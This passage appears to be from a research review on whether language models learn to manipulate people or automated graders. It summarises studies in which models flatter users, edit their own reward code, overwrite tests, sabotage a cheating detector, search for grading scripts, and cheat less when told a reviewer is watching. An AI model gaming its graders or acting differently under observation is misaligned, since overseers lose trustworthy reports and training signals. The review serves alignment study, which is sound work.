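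The checks before release had the same weakness. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it based on measures that included their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If a model has learned to please its raters, more ratings from similar people are unlikely to reveal the problem. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway. These testers responded differently from ordinary users even though both groups were human, so "human feedback" is too broad a category to predict what a model will learn.

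In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This may well discourage flattery that pleases users only briefly, but it could also reward a model for slowly changing what satisfies them.

### Programs as graders

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model that learns to please people might go on to tamper with a program. They trained the model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. Early tasks rewarded agreeing with a user's politics, and later ones rewarded altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it a task it had never trained on, in which it could edit the code that set its own reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in seven of these it also changed the tests that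 would have exposed the edit. Williams and colleagues point out that the tasks were carefully designed to lead towards this behaviour, and that it was still very rare.

A year later, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) found a stronger effect in the opposite direction, from programs to people. The researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training runs. As the model learned to cheat the automated tests, it also began to misbehave elsewhere. When asked to help write a tool for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool about 12% of the time. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but not in tasks where it worked as an agent. Because the documents had already described ways to cheat, the study doesn't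 show how often this would happen without them. It does show that misbehaviour learned under automated grading can extend beyond automated graders.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) followed the process step by step in two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B. The models earned a reward of 0.5 for code that compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. They could also overwrite the tests, although no prompt suggested doing so.

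At first, the models rewrote the tests in many attempts, but the new tests still checked the code, and the code failed them. After about ten training steps, the models tried to solve the problems honestly. They rarely succeeded, and from about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, this time with versions that checked nothing. Both models followed this sequence in all five runs.

Wu and Tang then changed how much reward honest work could earn, but not the grader. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never went back to cheating, though the weaker Llama model still did. When they limited how many correct solutions each training step could learn from, cheating returned sooner the tighter the limit was. The tests were equally easy to overwrite throughout, so a grader's weakness doesn't by itself determine whether a model learns to exploit it.

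They also examined what the models represented internally while cheating. They used pairs of everyday sentences to extract patterns of activity for taking a shortcut, deceiving someone, and knowing that an evaluator would check the work. The shortcut pattern separated cheating from other attempts almost perfectly, scoring 97 where chance is 50. The other two patterns tracked cheating less consistently. The models may have learned to rewrite the tests without representing this as deceiving anyone, in which case "manipulation" would fairly describe the effect of their cheating but not the motive.

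Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models a set of small grid puzzles designed in 2017 to test AI safety. The agent receives a visible reward, and a hidden score measures the behaviour the designers intended. In a puzzle where the agent can make its tomato plants look watered without watering them, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 on the visible reward and 3.4 on the hidden score. Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged 5.0 on both.

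Another puzzle, closer to the question of who is grading, has a forbidden shortcut to the goal, and the agent loses reward for taking it only when a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 by the visible reward and 13.4 by the hidden score. All four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, so the gap doesn't show that GPT-5-mini behaved worse when unsupervised. The prompts showed only the grid, the agent's symbol and the available moves, so the models had little way of knowing what the supervisor's symbol meant. Good scores can mislead for the same reason. One model did very well on a puzzle about accepting interruption because it mistook the interruption square for something to collect.

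Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. That reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. They attribute this to a lack of exploration. The models were competent enough to find a locally rewarding strategy early, and they settled on it before discovering the safe one. Larger models, different prompts and more precise credit for each action did not solve the problem.

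Training a model to object to cheating may not help much either. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught gpt-oss-20b a short written constitution that included a rule never to game an evaluation, then rewarded it in coding environments where it could cheat. The same reward training raised the original gpt-oss-20b's cheating rate from 3% to 38% on a set of impossible programming tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating. The models that had learned the constitution also learned to cheat, and automated monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating than of the original model's.

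In another experiment, Khursheed and colleagues had an automated judge reward answers to dangerous requests disguised as mathematics problems. After this training, models that knew the constitution argued in 92% of their harmful answers that its rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the model without it. Williams and colleagues found something similar in one of their therapy chatbots, which had been trained on rewards from simulated people. When they let it reason privately before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being.

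Larger models sometimes look for information about how they are graded. Højmark and colleagues report that some intermediate versions of o3 searched for the grading script and read it in up to a third of attempts at tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. They also describe a June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests, and METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

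### Changing only the stated grader

It is tempting to compare these results and ask whether people or programs are easier to manipulate. But the studies differ in nearly everything that could matter:

| Study | What gave the reward in training | What the model could influence |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Language models playing users | What a user believed and wanted to hear |
| Wen and colleagues | Models of human judgement, or two simple tests | How convincing its answer or program looked |
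| OpenAI | Several signals, including real users' ratings | Real users' feelings and opinions |
| Wu and Tang | Programming tests | The tests themselves |
| Çağatan and Zhao | Fixed rules in a grid | Its route and, in one puzzle, what it saw |

The models also ranged from one with 1.5 billion parameters to a leading commercial system, and honest work was much easier in some settings than in others. So if models cheated on tests more often than they lied to customers, that would be very weak evidence about whether the human caused the difference.

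No published experiment appears to have made Shah's comparison directly, by keeping the training signals fixed and changing only whether the model believes a person or a program is grading it. Several experiments come close. Harris and colleagues used labels that described how suggestible an evaluator was, but not whether it was human. Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed the grader rewards, but not who or what the grader was. Researchers steered Qwen's internal activity towards a human or an automated grader, but only after training.

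In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) varied the stated observer. They ran 100 debates in which copies of GPT-5.2 argued about whether AI is conscious. In some debates, they told the models that university researchers were monitoring and evaluating the debate. In others, they told them that an automated system was doing so with no humans observing, or that nobody was monitoring. Between the first and last rounds, the variety of words grew by 24.9% when the stated observers were human researchers, 22.2% when the stated observer was an automated system, and 20.6% when the models were told that nobody was monitoring.

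This is weak evidence for Covas and Hidalgo Toledo's claim that models respond more strongly to human evaluation. By their figures, the gap of 2.7 points between the human and automated observers has a standard error of about 2.5, and they found no significant difference between the automated observer and any other condition. Using a richer vocabulary is also not manipulation, and the experiment involved no training.

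Telling an agent that it will be observed can affect how often it cheats. In *Truthgate* (2026), a coding agent based on Claude Sonnet cheated on 22 of 60 tasks. When the prompt added that an AI reviewer would read the whole session to check for cheating or tampering with tests, the agent cheated on 8. It switched from cheating to honest work on 15 tasks and the other way on only one. But the notice also reminded the agent that cheating was unwelcome, so the observer may not have caused the drop. Even if it did, we can't tell from this result whether a human reviewer would have deterred the agent more or less.

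A cleaner test would train two copies of one model on the same automated reward, with prompts that name a person as the grader for one copy and a program for the other. The copies would soon write different replies and so receive different ratings, even though the response function was the same. To make the ratings identical too, researchers could train both copies on one fixed set of transcripts and scores and change only the line that names the grader. In either design, the prompts would have to state exactly what the grader rewards, because a model may otherwise assume that people enjoy compliments and programs don't. After training, researchers would test both copies with a persuadable person and a flawed program, neither of which had appeared in training.

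The hardest part may be getting the model to believe what it is told about its grader. Højmark and colleagues put their claims into training documents instead of prompts because a capable model might disbelieve a prompt or recognise it as a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 was told of a conflict between a grader and a user, judged that it was a test, and wrote its code the way the user preferred.
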